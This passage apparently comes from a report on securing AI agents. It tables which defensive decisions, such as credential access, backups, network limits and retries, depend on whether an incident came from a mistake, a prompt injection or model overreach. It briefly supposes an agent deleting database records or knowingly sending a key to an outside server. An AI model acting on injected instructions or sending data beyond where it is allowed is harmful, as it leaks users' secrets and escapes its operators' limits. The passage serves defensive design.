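Teams don't have to make one choice for everything. Some decisions come out the same whatever the cause, while others go wrong without it.

| Decision | Does it need the cause? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which credentials and files the agent can reach | No | A missing key can't leak, whoever or whatever looks for it |
| Backups | No | Restoring a deleted database works the same way, provided the agent can't reach the backup |
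| Limits on network access | No | They apply to every process on the machine |
| Whether to block an action | Usually not | The safeguard needs to know what the user authorised |
| Whether to let the agent try again | Yes, if there is evidence of it | A retry helps after a mistake and is risky after an injection |
| What to test | Yes | Testers have to stage particular causes |
| What to repair | Yes | A false belief, a malicious package and a flawed model need different fixes |
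| Who is responsible | Yes | It may be the user, a supplier, the model's developer or an attacker |
| Forecasts | Yes | Past counts are a better guide to accidents than to attacks |

Even the first three rows depend on the outcome. Backups don't help when a key leaks. OWASP recommends rate limits, which cap how many actions an agent can take in a given time, to reduce damage rather than prevent it. A rate limit could save most of a database from an agent that deletes records one by one, but a single upload is enough to leak a key.

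The decisions in the lower rows need different amounts of detail. A forecaster mainly needs to distinguish attacks from accidents. To find the right log, an investigator first needs to know whether the model requested the action or other code carried it out. Responsibility can depend on details that don't matter for the other decisions, such as whether a supplier published a malicious package or lost control of its account.

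Li and colleagues sensibly begin with the consequences, grouped as losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and then turn to adversaries and to failures that involve no adversary. A team that does the same can set its privileges, backups and network limits before it debates causes. It can then split the causes only as far as some decision requires. Shah and colleagues used a similar rule to draw up their risk areas.

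For the leaked key, separating mistakes from overreach would change the fix. If the model mistook an outside server for one of the company's, it needs a correct list of servers. If it knew the difference, it needs a clear rule about where it may send data and a safeguard that enforces the rule. The network limits would stay the same either way, as would the forecast in most cases.
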